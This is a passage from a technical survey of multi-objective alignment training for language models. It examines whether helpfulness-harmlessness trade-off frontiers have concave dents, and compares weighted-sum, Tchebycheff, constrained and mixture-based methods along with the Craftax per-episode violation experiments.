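| He and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | One per objective | 5 for weighted sums, 11 for MOC | None in the main tables | Plotted without values |
| Tan and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B and a 1B model | GPT-2 large | 6 | Spread across test prompts | Above or below, depending on the method |

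None of the three papers reports error bars across training seeds for its main comparison. Only Tan and colleagues print scores for both ends of the frontier and a middle point, which uses equal weights.

Gupta and colleagues train their model with objective weights drawn from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter α. Most draws put nearly all the weight on one objective when α is below 1, and are close to equal weights when it is above 1. Their most informative result is that, on the helpfulness and harmlessness data, a low α produced a model that could give helpful responses or harmless ones but could not balance the two, while a higher α made the model easier to steer.

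Both versions used the same network and reward models, so the network could represent balanced policies that training with a low α did not reach, and the gap was in the trained value set. On a summarization task, α had the opposite effect, with a high value making the results cluster around a single point. Lee and colleagues also compare fronts under different sampling distributions, and their method, MAESTRO, replaces the fixed distribution with an adversarial one.

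Gupta and colleagues also used another model, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, to compare 1,000 responses from MO-ODPO with responses from each baseline. MO-ODPO won more often, which makes it less likely that its advantage came from exploiting flaws in the reward models. But they made this comparison only at weights of 0.8/0.2 and 0.2/0.8, so it provides no evidence about the middle of the frontier.

The summary statistics in He and colleagues can't reveal a dent either. One is the rank correlation between the requested weights and the resulting trade-offs. It was 1 for the weighted-sum models, but models can be in the right order along a curve with a dent. Another is hypervolume, the area that the measured points dominate above a fixed reference point. For helpfulness and harmlessness, it was 10.22 for MOC and 9.05 for the weighted-sum models, but these totals don't show the shape of either curve.

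Hypervolume also depends on the number of points. On a straight frontier from (1, 0) to (0, 1), with (0, 0) as the reference point, five evenly spaced models have a hypervolume of 0.375, while eleven have 0.45. Some of MOC's advantage could therefore come from having eleven points instead of five, but not all of it, since two other methods with eleven points scored only 8.91 and 9.26.

### Where the middle points lie

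The table compares the scores that Tan and colleagues published for their 8B model with the line segment between two specialists, each trained on one objective. The published labels for the specialists appear to be swapped, because the one labelled as the helpfulness specialist has the lower helpfulness score, so the table labels them by their scores. The last two columns give each model's distance in harmlessness from the segment, calculated from the published averages.

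| Model | Reward-model scores (helpful, harmless) | Judge scores (helpful, harmless) | Distance on reward models | Distance on judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness specialist | (−0.35, 1.12) | (3.57, 8.71) | End | End |
| Helpfulness specialist | (1.91, −1.23) | (5.79, 8.47) | End | End |
| Rewarded Soups | (−0.68, −0.09) | (4.03, 8.33) | Worse than the harmlessness specialist on both | 0.33 below |
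| Rewards-in-Context | (1.42, −0.10) | (4.41, 8.56) | 0.62 above | 0.06 below |
| GAPO | (1.72, −0.33) | (5.18, 8.87) | 0.70 above | 0.33 above |
| PLC | (1.93, 0.18) | (5.71, 9.28) | Better than the helpfulness specialist on both | 0.80 above |

Rewarded Soups averages the parameters of the two specialists, and the resulting model is below the segment on both kinds of score. GAPO, which uses multiple-gradient descent, and PLC start from the same base model and reach points well above the segment, so the averaged model is not on the network's frontier. Its low scores show only that averaging parameters worked badly here, though a plot of just the two specialists and the averaged model would show a deep dent. The same holds for the 1B model.

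Rewards-in-Context, which puts the desired reward levels in the prompt, is the only method on different sides of the segment under the two graders. It falls short by 0.06 under the judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, which is less than the standard error and too small to matter. The judge scored 500 responses from each model, and this model's harmlessness scores had a standard deviation of 2.29, so the standard error is 2.29/√500, or about 0.10. On the 1B model, Rewards-in-Context was above the segment under both graders.

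The points above the segment are evidence against a dent there, but only for these two specialists, which may not have reached the true ends of the frontier. PLC scored slightly higher than the helpfulness specialist on helpfulness and much higher on harmlessness, so that specialist is not on the frontier. With better-trained specialists, the segment could be higher, and some of the middle points could fall below it. The comparison also doesn't control for KL divergence from the reference model, which may differ between the models.

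None of the rows comes from plain weighted-sum training. Tan and colleagues approximate it by removing the filter from PLC. This version levelled off at lower rewards than the full method, and they suggest it converged too early. That explanation concerns training and does not require a concave frontier.

Their appendix describes a measured curve as concave, but for harmlessness against humor. The models were also balancing helpfulness, which the plot leaves out. A frontier without a dent can look concave in such a plot. In an invented example, three specialists have values (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and a balanced model has (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). The balanced model lies on the flat triangle between the specialists. In a plot of only the first two objectives, it sits at (0.33, 0.33) and appears well below (0.5, 0.5), the midpoint of (1, 0) and (0, 1), because the plot omits its value on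 the third objective.

### Papers that infer a dent from other evidence

*A Tale of Two Problems* (2026) reports irregular results from a weighted-sum sweep on a language model. The paper attributes them to the "highly nonconvex nature" of the problem, citing networks with billions of parameters and highly nonlinear operations. That describes the loss as a function of the parameters, which can be non-convex even if the value set is convex. We would expect irregular results if some training runs stopped at poor solutions. The experiment also has five objectives, including verbosity, so it isn't a sweep of helpfulness against harmlessness.

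*EvoPref* (2026) replaces gradient training with an evolutionary search that keeps an archive of varied solutions. Over 30 runs, the archives contained 187 solutions on average. Some had helpfulness above 0.85 and harmlessness of 0.76, while others had harmlessness above 0.95 and helpfulness of 0.72. Solutions from gradient methods clustered in a narrow region. Helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of −0.67 across the archive, so they do conflict, but the frontier could still curve outward, curve inward or be straight.

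A weighted-sum sweep is more likely to return a single narrow cluster if the frontier has a sharp outward corner, which is optimal for a wide range of weights, or if training hardly responds to the weights. A dent in the middle of the frontier would instead produce two clusters with a gap between them.

*Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* (2026) reports that its MORA method raised overall reward by an average of 4.6% when it trained on several objectives at once. When it trained on them in sequence, it improved single preferences by 5% to 12.4% while keeping harmlessness above 97%. If a new method improves both objectives, the earlier models were not on the network's frontier. Average gains don't show whether the old or the new frontier curves inward anywhere.

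### Why a weighted-sum sweep leaves a gap instead of a dent

A well-trained weighted-sum model can't lie in a dent in the frontier, because a model at one end of the dent would have a higher weighted score. A dent in a weighted-sum sweep is therefore a sign of failed training, unless noise or the KL penalty caused it. If the value set has a real concave part, the sweep should skip it and leave a gap.

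Gaps between models can also appear even when weighted-sum training can reach the whole frontier, because evenly spaced weights usually give unevenly spaced models. On the quarter-circle frontier, for example, raising the weight on the first objective from 0.5 to 0.6 moves the best point 11.3 degrees along the arc, while raising it from 0.9 to 1 moves it only 6.3 degrees. A developer who saw only these points might suspect that something was missing in the middle. *SURF* (2026) proposes a way to choose weights that cover the frontier evenly.

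Training more models at weights between those on either side of a gap helps show what causes it. Where the frontier curves outward, halving the step between weights roughly halves the distance between models, so the gap soon fills. Where the frontier curves inward or is straight, the gap stays open, and weights of 0.499 and 0.501 can give models at opposite ends of it. Training that misses good middle policies can also leave a lasting gap, as with the CC response in the three-token model, so a gap that remains is a reason to test further.

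### Comparing a middle model with a mixture

A suitable test compares a model aimed at the gap with a response-level mixture of the models on either side. Because a weighted sum may skip the gap, the middle model needs another training target, such as the highest harmlessness at a required level of helpfulness. The comparison has four steps:

1. Train the middle model and its two neighbours on the same prompts for the same number of updates, with several seeds each.
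2. Form the mixture by tossing a coin for each prompt to decide which neighbour responds. This needs no further training, and the mixture's expected scores are the averages of the neighbours' scores.
3. Estimate the mixture's KL divergence from the reference model, and adjust the middle model's β until its own KL divergence matches.
4. Score both on new prompts with graders that played no part in the training, and calculate error bars that include differences between seeds as well as between prompts.

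For the third step, the mixture's KL divergence is the average of ln(p(y)/π_ref(y)) over responses y sampled from the mixture, where p(y) is the mean of the two neighbours' probabilities for y. The average of the neighbours' own KL divergences is usually higher, so matching that instead would let the middle model move too far from the reference model.

The mixture also benefits from two training runs, while the middle model has only one. A fair comparison would train the middle model twice and keep the version that does better on the training rewards. Choosing by the final test scores would bias the result in the middle model's favor.

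If the middle model scores clearly below the mixture on both objectives, the developer can test whether the network can represent anything better by fine-tuning the same network to imitate responses sampled from the mixture. If the resulting model matches the mixture's scores, the network can represent a policy on the segment, and the shortfall came from how the middle model was trained. If imitation fails from several starting points, limited capacity becomes a more likely explanation, but not a certain one, because imitation also relies on gradient training.

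*Swiss-Knife* (2026) has several parts of this design. It steers a 7B model with separate adapters for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and evaluates it at seven settings: each objective alone, each pair equally weighted, and all three equally weighted. It uses 120 held-out prompts per setting, another language model as the judge, and baselines matched for computation. Each equally weighted pair lies between two single-objective settings, so the responses needed for the mixtures already exist.

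Its summary score, however, is the harmonic mean of the three objectives, which would hide a dent in the frontier. For two scores a and b, the harmonic mean is 2ab/(a + b). In the chatbot example, the compromise policy scores 0.4 and both ends score 0, so the compromise looks like a success. An even mixture of the two ends would score 0.5, but the shortfall would be visible only if the comparison included that mixture.

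### How much noise can imitate a dent

Suppose two models at the ends of a frontier score (0.70, 0.50) and (0.50, 0.70), a model between them scores (0.58, 0.58), and every score has an independent standard error of 0.02. An even mixture of the end models has expected scores of (0.60, 0.60), so the frontier appears to have a dent at the middle model, which is 0.02 below the mixture on each score.

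To test this, average the two objectives. The middle model's average is 0.58, with a standard error of 0.02/√2, or 0.014. The mixture's average is 0.60 and comes from four scores, so its standard error is 0.02/√4, or 0.010. The difference of 0.02 has a standard error of

√(0.014² + 0.010²) ≈ 0.017,

so the dent is about 1.2 standard errors deep. If the true frontier were straight, noise alone would produce a dent at least this deep about one time in eight.

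Three times as much independent data would reduce the standard error to 0.010, making a dent of this size equal to two standard errors. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, the developer would need about six times the current amount of data. Adding prompts reduces only the noise that comes from prompts. If most of the noise comes from differences between training seeds, the developer has to train more models.

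A false alarm is more likely if the developer searches a whole sweep for the deepest dent. A sweep with 11 weights has nine middle points. If the frontier were straight and the comparisons independent, the chance of at least one dent of 1.2 standard errors or more would be about 70%. The exact figure would differ in a real sweep because the comparisons share some of their models. The developer can avoid the problem by choosing the middle point in advance or by repeating the suspicious one with new seeds.

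The standard error of 0.017 assumes that the errors in a model's helpfulness and harmlessness scores are independent. They may not be, since a prompt that draws unusually helpful responses may also draw unusually harmful ones. If the errors have a correlation of −0.5, they partly cancel in the average, so the standard error falls to 0.012 and the same dent is 1.6 standard errors deep. A positive correlation would raise the standard error and make the dent fewer standard errors deep. Giving all the models the same prompts and analysing the difference on each prompt accounts for such correlations automatically.

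If the middle model was trained on a weighted sum of helpfulness and harmlessness rewards, even a statistically clear dent in the frontier at equal KL would show only that training had failed to find a better policy.

### The shape depends on the scale

All these comparisons also depend on how the scores are scaled. Adding a constant to a score or multiplying it by a positive number keeps straight segments straight, so the linear scaling that Gupta and colleagues apply to their rewards does not affect the comparisons. A nonlinear scale can create or remove a dent in the frontier, even if it leaves the ranking of responses unchanged.

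Reward models trained on pairwise comparisons usually score responses in log-odds. If one response scores x higher than another, the predicted probability that people prefer it is 1/(1 + e^(−x)). A developer can report the rewards themselves or the predicted win rates against a fixed response.

Suppose two end models have rewards of (3, 0) and (0, 3), a middle model has (1.4, 1.4), and all of a given model's responses have the same scores. The midpoint of the ends is (1.5, 1.5), so the middle model sits in a dent, 0.1 below the midpoint on each objective. Against a fixed response with rewards of (0, 0), the end models have predicted win rates of about (0.95, 0.50) and (0.50, 0.95), with a midpoint of (0.73, 0.73). The middle model's predicted win rates are about (0.80, 0.80), which is above that midpoint, so the dent has become a bulge. This happens because win rates level off as rewards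 rise, so the end models gain little from their highest scores.

The result is the opposite if all the signs are flipped. When the end models have rewards of (−3, 0) and (0, −3) and the middle model has (−1.4, −1.4), the middle model is 0.1 above the segment's midpoint on each objective. In win rates, it is below the midpoint, at 0.20 on each objective compared with 0.27.

Both scales are valid, but they average different quantities. In the first example, the mixture has a higher average reward than the middle model but a lower average win rate. The ideal value set is convex on both scales because each scores every response separately and then averages the scores. The choice of scale still affects which policies are on the frontier, and if a network is limited to certain policies, its frontier can have a dent on one scale and none on the other.

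The mixture argument no longer applies if a developer rescales the scores after averaging them. Suppose two end models have average scores of (1, 0) and (0, 1), so their even mixture is at (0.5, 0.5). If the developer squares these averages before plotting them, the end models stay where they are and the mixture moves to (0.25, 0.25). The plot then shows a deep dent at the mixture, and no coin toss between the two end models can reach the midpoint between them on this scale.

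Graders can differ in what they measure as well as in their units. In Tan and colleagues' results, the two specialists' harmlessness scores differ by 2.35 under the reward model, but by only 0.24 on the judge's 0-to-10 scale. One reason may be that the judge is instructed to lower the harmlessness score for refusing an innocent question, so the score partly measures helpfulness. The harmlessness specialist often evades questions. When asked whether to skip paying a ticket, it replied, "What do you mean?" Under the judge's scoring, there is hardly any trade-off between the specialists, and PLC scores higher than both on harmlessness.

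Some safety measures are not averages of per-response scores. Suppose one model never gives a harmful response, another gives one 20% of the time, and a developer counts a model as failing a prompt if any of ten attempts produces harm. The first model never fails and the second fails 89% of the time, so the midpoint is 45%. A mixture that chooses between them by coin toss before each attempt has a 10% chance of harm per attempt and fails 65% of the time. If it instead tosses the coin once per prompt and uses the same model for all ten attempts, it fails 45% of the time.

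## Ways to reach trade-offs that a weighted sum misses

A developer who suspects a dent in a network's frontier can change the training objective so that a single model reaches it, or combine several models to get above it. The memoryless two-token model is a useful test for both approaches. Its whole frontier lies below the straight line between its endpoints, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a weighted sum reaches only those endpoints. The best point the model can represent with equal scores on both objectives is (0.25, 0.25).

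### Improving the worst objective

Weighted Tchebycheff scalarization measures how far each objective falls short of an ideal value and reduces the largest weighted shortfall. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, define it for a policy π as

maxᵢ λᵢ(zᵢ − Vᵢ(π)),

where λᵢ is the weight on objective i and zᵢ is the highest value any policy achieves on that objective alone, plus a small constant. Training minimizes this quantity, so it always works on whichever objective is doing worst after weighting.

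In the memoryless model, the ideal values are (1, 1), ignoring the small constant. At (0.25, 0.25), both shortfalls are 0.75. Every other point on the frontier has one value below 0.25, so its larger shortfall is above 0.75. Equal weights therefore select (0.25, 0.25). Other weights select other points. For example, weights of about 0.68 and 0.32 select (0.5625, 0.0625), because they make its shortfalls of 0.4375 and 0.9375 count equally.

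The same method works for any Pareto-optimal value vector v. Setting each λᵢ in proportion to 1/(zᵢ − vᵢ) makes all of v's weighted shortfalls equal. Any policy whose largest weighted shortfall is no greater than v's must then be at least as good as v on every objective. Since nothing dominates v, that policy's value vector must be v. No step averages two policies, so the argument also holds for nonconvex value sets.

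Qiu and colleagues prove this kind of coverage for both stochastic and deterministic policies in finite processes. Tchebycheff weights also give better control on straight edges, where a weighted sum leaves every point tied. In their example, two actions have rewards (0.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.2), and Tchebycheff weights of 2/3 and 1/3 select the mixture with expected rewards (0.6, 0.4).

Tchebycheff weights can also return a dominated policy. In a second example by Qiu and colleagues, one action has rewards (0.8, 0.7) and another has (0.8, 0.2). If the small constant is 0.01 and the first objective's weight is at least 51 times the second's, both actions have their largest weighted shortfall on the first objective, where their rewards are equal, so they tie. The second action is only weakly Pareto-optimal, meaning that no alternative improves on it in every objective.

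A smooth version replaces the maximum with

μ ln Σᵢ exp(λᵢ(zᵢ − Vᵢ)/μ),

where μ > 0 sets the amount of smoothing. This removes such ties, because any improvement on any objective with a positive weight lowers the total. It also has a gradient everywhere, while the plain maximum has a kink where the worst objective changes.

Too much smoothing brings back the original problem. As μ grows, the formula approaches a constant plus the average weighted shortfall, which ranks policies as a weighted sum does. In the memoryless model with equal weights, (0.25, 0.25) is the best point only if μ is below about 0.2. At μ = 0.3, the ends score better.

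### What the nonlinear objective costs

A weighted sum lets an engineer score each step or response separately. The largest shortfall among the average scores can't be split up this way, because how much a response helps depends on what the model does elsewhere. Computing the largest shortfall for each response instead changes what training optimizes. In the memoryless model, every text scores zero on at least one objective, so all four would have the same largest shortfall and training would have no basis for favoring any of them.

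Training can instead maintain running estimates of the average rewards. Each step follows the gradient of the objective with the largest weighted shortfall. The smooth version uses a weighted sum of the gradients, with weights that depend on the current shortfalls. Starting from p = q = 0.3, this procedure raises both probabilities until they reach 0.5, whereas ordinary training with a weight of 0.6 ended at BB from the same starting point.

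Methods that plan backwards from the end of a process can also fail. *Optimising Utility Functions in Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (Rodriguez-Soto, 2026) gives a two-step example. The first step always gives a reward of (1, 0), and in the second the agent chooses between (2, 20) and (3, 1). The score depends on the weighted distance from the ideal point (3.5, 20), with weights 1 and 1/19.

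The totals from the start are (3, 20) and (4, 1), with largest weighted distances of 0.5 and 1, so the first choice is better. From the second step, the largest weighted distances are 1.5 and 1, so the second choice is better. No deterministic policy is optimal from both states. Rodriguez-Soto also proves that for some smooth utility functions that increase in every objective, no policy of any kind is optimal from every state.

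Qiu and colleagues find a Tchebycheff solution by rewriting the largest shortfall as a maximum over a second set of weights. Their algorithm alternates between shifting those weights toward the objective that lags most and improving the policy on the resulting weighted sum. To come within ε of the best score, it needs a number of samples proportional to 1/ε², up to logarithmic factors. A variant explores the environment once, then uses that data to compute a policy for any preference.

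These algorithms rely on mixtures of policies, and Qiu and colleagues leave the deterministic case open. In the memoryless model, if each round fully optimized the policy for the current weighted sum, the model would switch between AA and BB. The average over rounds would approach (0.5, 0.5), which is a good result for a mixture, but no single round would produce (0.25, 0.25). Tchebycheff scalarization covers a concave frontier, but an algorithm that solves it through weighted sums may not.

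*Enabling Pareto-Stationarity Exploration in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Hairi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) avoids full optimization with MOCHA, an algorithm that combines Tchebycheff weights with multiple-gradient descent. With suitable learning rates, the number of samples MOCHA needs also grows roughly as 1/ε² and depends on the smallest weight.

But here ε measures the distance from Pareto stationarity, not from the best Tchebycheff score. Hairi and colleagues accept this weaker target because finding even a weakly Pareto-optimal policy is NP-hard in general. A Pareto-stationary policy can be far from a good compromise, as the three-token example showed. MOCHA did better than earlier methods in simulations on KuaiRand, a large dataset of short-video recommendations.

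### Tests on non-convex frontiers

*GraphAllocBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a set of resource-allocation problems, some with deliberately non-convex frontiers. An agent divides resources among a city's needs, and one policy has to serve every preference the user might state. The policy acts deterministically in evaluation, so random mixtures can't fill in the non-convex parts of the frontier.

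Jiang and colleagues tried several ways of combining the objectives and found the smooth Tchebycheff version the most robust on highly non-convex frontiers, but they give no figures for this comparison. On their baseline problem, which has a smooth convex frontier, the method achieved all of the ideal hypervolume. On the two hardest non-convex problems, 1c and 3b, it averaged 28% and 30% over five seeds. Three other algorithms achieved at most 21% on either problem, but results on 1c varied so much between seeds that the ranking there is uncertain.

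Besides non-convexity, both problems have sparse rewards and frontiers broken into separate pieces, which also make them difficult. In 1c, agents often spent resources on an objective but stopped before it yielded any reward. A method that can select a point in principle will still miss it if training never finds the policy that achieves it.

The ideal point, which is the best achievable value of each objective, is another source of error. Developers rarely know it, so Jiang and colleagues use the best values seen so far and update them during training. They acknowledge that this can make training unstable.

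A wrong estimate also changes the trade-off. Suppose the developer of the memoryless model underestimates the most the second objective can reach, putting it at 0.5. With equal weights, training then equalizes 1 − x and 0.5 − y, which gives (0.5625, 0.0625) instead of (0.25, 0.25), so the second objective ends up far lower.

### Linear and Tchebycheff training in language models

*Panacea* (Zhong, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared the two objectives on language models. Its method trains a single model for all preferences. It adds low-rank adapters to the model's layers and inserts the user's preference weights, multiplied by a learned scale, directly into the adapters. During training, it draws new preference weights for every batch.

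Zhong and colleagues prove that Panacea recovers the entire frontier with either a weighted sum or the Tchebycheff objective. The proof assumes that the model can reach the maximum of the combined objective for every set of weights, and that it can represent every probability distribution over responses. They call both assumptions "easy to satisfy".

The second assumption is much stronger than the first. It makes every mixture of two policies available, so the frontier has no dents. As the earlier parameter count showed, no network of fixed size can satisfy it literally. A memoryless model that received the weights as an input could satisfy the first assumption but violate the second. Weighted sums would then recover only the two ends of its frontier, while the Tchebycheff objective would recover all of it.

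The proof also assumes that the value of a mixture is exactly the average of its members' values. This is true for expected rewards but not for several of Panacea's training objectives, which contain logarithms of the response probabilities. The conclusion still holds with a small change to the proof. For supervised training and for rewards with a KL penalty, a mixture does at least as well as the average. For DPO, the mixture can be replaced with the normalized geometric mean of the two policies, which averages their log-probability differences. The DPO objective is concave in those differences, so this policy also does at least as well as the average. An unrestricted policy therefore has no dent in its frontier under any of these three objectives.

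Zhong and colleagues used DPO to train models for helpfulness and harmlessness, starting from two 7-billion-parameter Llama models. They scored each model by how often its implicit reward was higher for the preferred response in a labelled pair. Lower sparsity and spacing mean that the solutions are more evenly spread.

| Starting model | Objective | Hypervolume | Sparsity | Spacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
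| Llama 1 | Weighted sum | 0.322 | 0.30 | 2.51 |
| Llama 1 | Tchebycheff | 0.317 | 0.95 | 3.25 |
| Llama 2 | Weighted sum | 0.337 | 0.36 | 3.12 |
| Llama 2 | Tchebycheff | 0.334 | 0.53 | 3.71 |

Weighted sums did slightly better on every measure. A deep dent in the middle of the frontier should have favored Tchebycheff training, so these results show no sign of one. The evidence is limited because the differences in hypervolume are tiny and the scores measure how models rank responses they are given, not the responses they write.

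### Constraints and moving multipliers

A developer can also target a middle point by setting a minimum for one objective. If the second objective of the memoryless model must be at least 0.25, the Lagrangian method maximizes x + λ(y − 0.25). With a fixed λ, this is a weighted sum that selects AA when λ is below 1 and BB when λ is above 1.

Many algorithms therefore adjust λ during training. Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, use the update

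λ ← λ + η(Ĉ − d),

where Ĉ is the recent average number of violations per episode, d is the number allowed and η is a step size. They keep λ between zero and a fixed maximum. The multiplier rises while the agent breaks the constraint and falls while it has room to spare. Singh and colleagues point out that the objective is still a linear combination in expectation.

Adjusting λ helps most when the frontier curves outward. Some fixed multiplier would then meet the constraint exactly, and updating λ saves the developer from guessing it. On a straight edge, the only suitable multiplier gives every point on the edge the same score, but updating λ can push the policy back whenever it drifts too far to one side.

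No fixed multiplier reaches a trade-off in a dent. If training fully optimizes the memoryless model after each update, λ hovers around 1 and the model flips between AA and BB. It has to spend a quarter of the time at BB to keep the average of the second objective at 0.25. A developer who saves these checkpoints and picks one at random for each response gets (0.75, 0.25), which is much better than (0.25, 0.25), but a developer who keeps only the last checkpoint gets AA or BB.

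Smaller training steps don't solve this. With p = q = 0.5 and λ = 1, the slopes are zero and the model meets the constraint exactly, so training that starts there stays there. But a small disturbance grows, either steadily or in widening swings, however quickly λ adjusts.

Subtracting a squared penalty, (ρ/2)(y − 0.25)², from the objective can keep the model at (0.25, 0.25). At λ = 1, this point is a local optimum when ρ is above 4 and the best point overall when ρ is above 16. The penalty can do this because it is not linear in the average rewards, but this also gives it the same drawbacks as the Tchebycheff objective.

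### Mixing the models at the ends

Reaching (0.25, 0.25) may not be worthwhile. A response-level mixture that picks AA or BB with equal probability scores (0.5, 0.5), twice as much on both objectives. Both of its members come from ordinary weighted-sum training. If the second objective only has to reach 0.25, the mixture can use AA three quarters of the time and get 0.75 on the first.

This holds for every point that weighted sums miss. With two objectives, a mixture of at most two policies that weighted sums select can match or beat the missed point on both. With m objectives, m policies are enough. So if a developer can randomize between models, and only average scores matter, they lose nothing by missing a concave part of the frontier. They need well-trained models on either side of the concave part and the right probability of using each.

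Choosing between models at random requires the developer to store and run several of them, and identical requests can get very different treatment. A user who gets a refusal can also start a new conversation and hope for the other model. If an independent fair coin flip picks the model for each conversation, the chance of getting the more compliant one at least once in three attempts is 87.5%. Assigning each account permanently to one model prevents this, but then some users always get the more compliant one.

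One network can replace the separate models if it has the capacity for both policies. Before each response, the system draws a random bit and adds it to the input. If the memoryless model can use this bit, it can set p = q = 1 when the bit is 1 and p = q = 0 when it is 0. Its second token still can't depend on its first, but both depend on the same bit, so they always match and the value is (0.5, 0.5). The bit has to stay the same for the whole response, because drawing a new one for each token would bring the value back to (0.25, 0.25).

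Training on one weighted sum won't teach the model to use the bit, because the same policy is best whatever the bit is. The developer has to train it with different weights for each value of the bit, for instance favoring the first objective when the bit is 1 and the second when it is 0. A model like Panacea, which already takes the weights as an input, needs no new training, because the system can draw the weights at random for each conversation.

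### Averaging the parameters of the models

Rewarded Soups averages the specialists' parameters instead of choosing between the specialists at random. The developer trains one model per objective and can then produce any intermediate model without further training. But the averaged model's values may not match those of a random mixture. In the memoryless model, averaging p = q = 1 and p = q = 0 gives p = q = 0.5, which is worth (0.25, 0.25). Interpolation happens to trace the memoryless model's whole frontier, but it never gets above it.

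Averaging can give a worse result when the network can do more. Suppose a model with memory has separate log-odds of writing A as its first token, as its second token after an A, and as its second token after a B. An AA specialist might have the log-odds (10, 10, 10) and a BB specialist (−10, −10, −10). A model with their average, (0, 0, 0), writes all four texts equally often and has value (0.25, 0.25).

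But if each specialist had left the log-odds it almost never uses at zero, the two specialists would be (10, 10, 0) and (−10, 0, −10). Their average, (0, 5, −5), repeats its first token 99.3% of the time and has a value of about (0.497, 0.497). The specialists write the same texts in both cases almost every time, so the developer can't predict from their scores which result averaging will give.

Interpolation can even weaken a behaviour that both models share. If a model's log-odds of writing A are the product of two parameters, a model with parameters (3, 3) or (−3, −3) writes A almost every time, but a model with their average, (0, 0), writes it half the time. Starting all the specialists from the same base model makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

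Zhong and colleagues used Rewarded Soups as a baseline for Panacea. In RLHF on helpfulness and harmlessness, Rewarded Soups had a hypervolume of 517 against Panacea's 915 with Llama 1, and 519 against 840 with Llama 2. Under DPO the hypervolumes were much closer, at 0.319 against 0.322 and 0.318 against 0.337. On a task with ten objectives, such as humor and formality, Rewarded Soups had 0.01 and Panacea had 0.12.

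Panacea trains on intermediate weights and Rewarded Soups does not, which Zhong and colleagues give as the reason for the difference. In the Llama 1 experiment, Panacea also beat eleven models trained separately, one for each set of weights. Those models are supposed to show the best achievable performance, so their training must not have reached the best the network could do.

### When averages are the wrong target

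The case for mixtures assumes that good and bad outcomes can offset each other. A person who receives dangerous advice in one conversation gains nothing from an overcautious refusal in someone else's. Such cases call for the earlier distinction between utility that comes from averages and utility that comes from single outcomes. If a utility function u turns a vector of rewards into a single number, and G is the vector of total rewards in one episode, the two objectives are

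u(E[G]) and E[u(G)].

Under scalarized expected returns, we average the rewards over many episodes and then score the average. Rodriguez-Soto illustrates this with a commuter who cares about average travel time over months. Under expected scalarized returns, we score each episode separately and then average the scores. The two are identical for a weighted sum, because the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages.

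A mixture of responses can rank differently depending on whether the utility is applied to its average scores or to each response. In the chatbot example, let the utility be the smaller of helpfulness and harmlessness, and suppose that every compromise response scores (0.4, 0.4). An even mixture of full answers and refusals averages (0.5, 0.5), so applying the utility to average scores gives the mixture 0.5 and the compromise 0.4. Applying it to each response gives every full answer and refusal 0, while the compromise still gets 0.4. In that case, the compromise that weighted-sum training misses is better than the mixture.

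This objection to mixtures supports a compromise model only if the model's individual responses are compromises. The memoryless model at the missed point (0.25, 0.25) doesn't meet this condition. Half of its texts score on neither objective, and each of the others scores on only one. Every text is worth 0 under the same utility, so the model is no better than the mixture.

When utility is computed for each episode, the expected utility of a mixture of policies is the average of its members' expected utilities, so no mixture can beat its best member. Once the developer has chosen a utility function, dents in the frontier of average rewards no longer matter.

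If an episode is a single response, training is also simple, because the utility is one number per finished response and ordinary RLHF can use it as the reward. For longer episodes, the right action may depend on the rewards so far, so the policy has to keep track of them.

The two views agree when the target is zero harm. The number of violations in an episode can't be negative, so an average of zero means that, with probability one, an episode has none. The views differ when some harm remains and its distribution across episodes matters. An agent that commits one violation in every episode has the same average as one that alternates between none and two, so any weighted sum gives them the same penalty.

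### Four ways to train an agent in Craftax

Singh and colleagues tested this difference in Craftax, a survival game in which an agent gathers resources and fights creatures. They wrote three rules that reduce the agent's score when it follows them: don't kill harmless animals, don't harvest more than eight units of wood, and don't kill hostile creatures from more than five tiles away.

They compared four kinds of training. One subtracted a fixed penalty for each violation and could end the episode early, and another swept five weights on the ethical reward. A third used the adaptive multiplier with a limit on average violations. The fourth maximized a per-episode utility,

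σ(12(k + 0.5 − v)) R − v,

where R is the episode's game reward, v is its number of violations, k is the number allowed, and σ is the S-shaped function 1/(1 + e^(−x)). A stricter version allowed no violations and charged 10 for each.

With one violation allowed, an episode with a game reward of 30 has a utility of about 28.9 if it contains one violation and −1.9 if it contains two. Killing one animal adds about 2.5 to the game reward, so the first violation can be worthwhile, but the second lowers the utility by about 30.8. A weighted sum subtracts the same amount for each violation.

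To train on this utility, Singh and colleagues rewarded the agent at each step with the change in utility since the previous step. Without discounting, these changes add up exactly to the utility of the whole episode. They also gave the agent its accumulated rewards as input, so that its actions could depend on how much of its allowance remained.

The four methods were indistinguishable on average reward and average violations, but they differed in the worst tenth of episodes. Those episodes had the following averages at matched average reward and an allowance of one violation.

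| Training | Violations in the worst tenth of episodes |
|---|---|
| Per-episode utility | 1.04 ± 0.07 |
| Adaptive multiplier | 1.14 ± 0.03 |
| Weight sweep | 2.20 ± 0.20 |

If no episode had more than two violations, 1.04 would mean that about 0.4% of all episodes exceeded the allowance, and 1.14 about 1.4%. That difference is small relative to the spread of the results, but the difference from the weight sweep is large. The gap between the multiplier and the sweep is harder to explain, because both objectives are linear in violations. It may depend on which settings happened to match in average reward, since the sweep had only five weights and the multiplier only four limits.

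As a control, Singh and colleagues also trained a weighted-sum agent that could see its accumulated rewards. It did not reproduce the per-episode agent's advantage, so they attribute that advantage to the objective and not to the extra information. Weighted sums missed a difference between policies with the same averages, but the experiment gives no evidence that they missed a trade-off between averages, since the weight sweep reached the same average frontier as the nonlinear method.

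You also can't tell from a language model's average harmlessness whether its harm is spread thinly across conversations or concentrated in a few, and training on a weighted sum doesn't favor either. It is less clear how much a per-episode objective would help a chatbot. In Craftax, a program counts every violation exactly, and all violations of a rule count the same. For a chatbot, the harm scores come from a reward model and contain errors, and one dangerous answer can matter more than a thousand rude ones.

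The Craftax agents also learned from scratch, without a KL penalty toward a reference model that already misbehaves. Each result rests on about 2,400 episodes over three seeds, so the worst tenth contains about 240, which is too few to measure very rare harms. A chatbot's developer would have to decide what counts as an episode, because a limit of one lapse per conversation still allows a hundred lapses over a user's hundred conversations.
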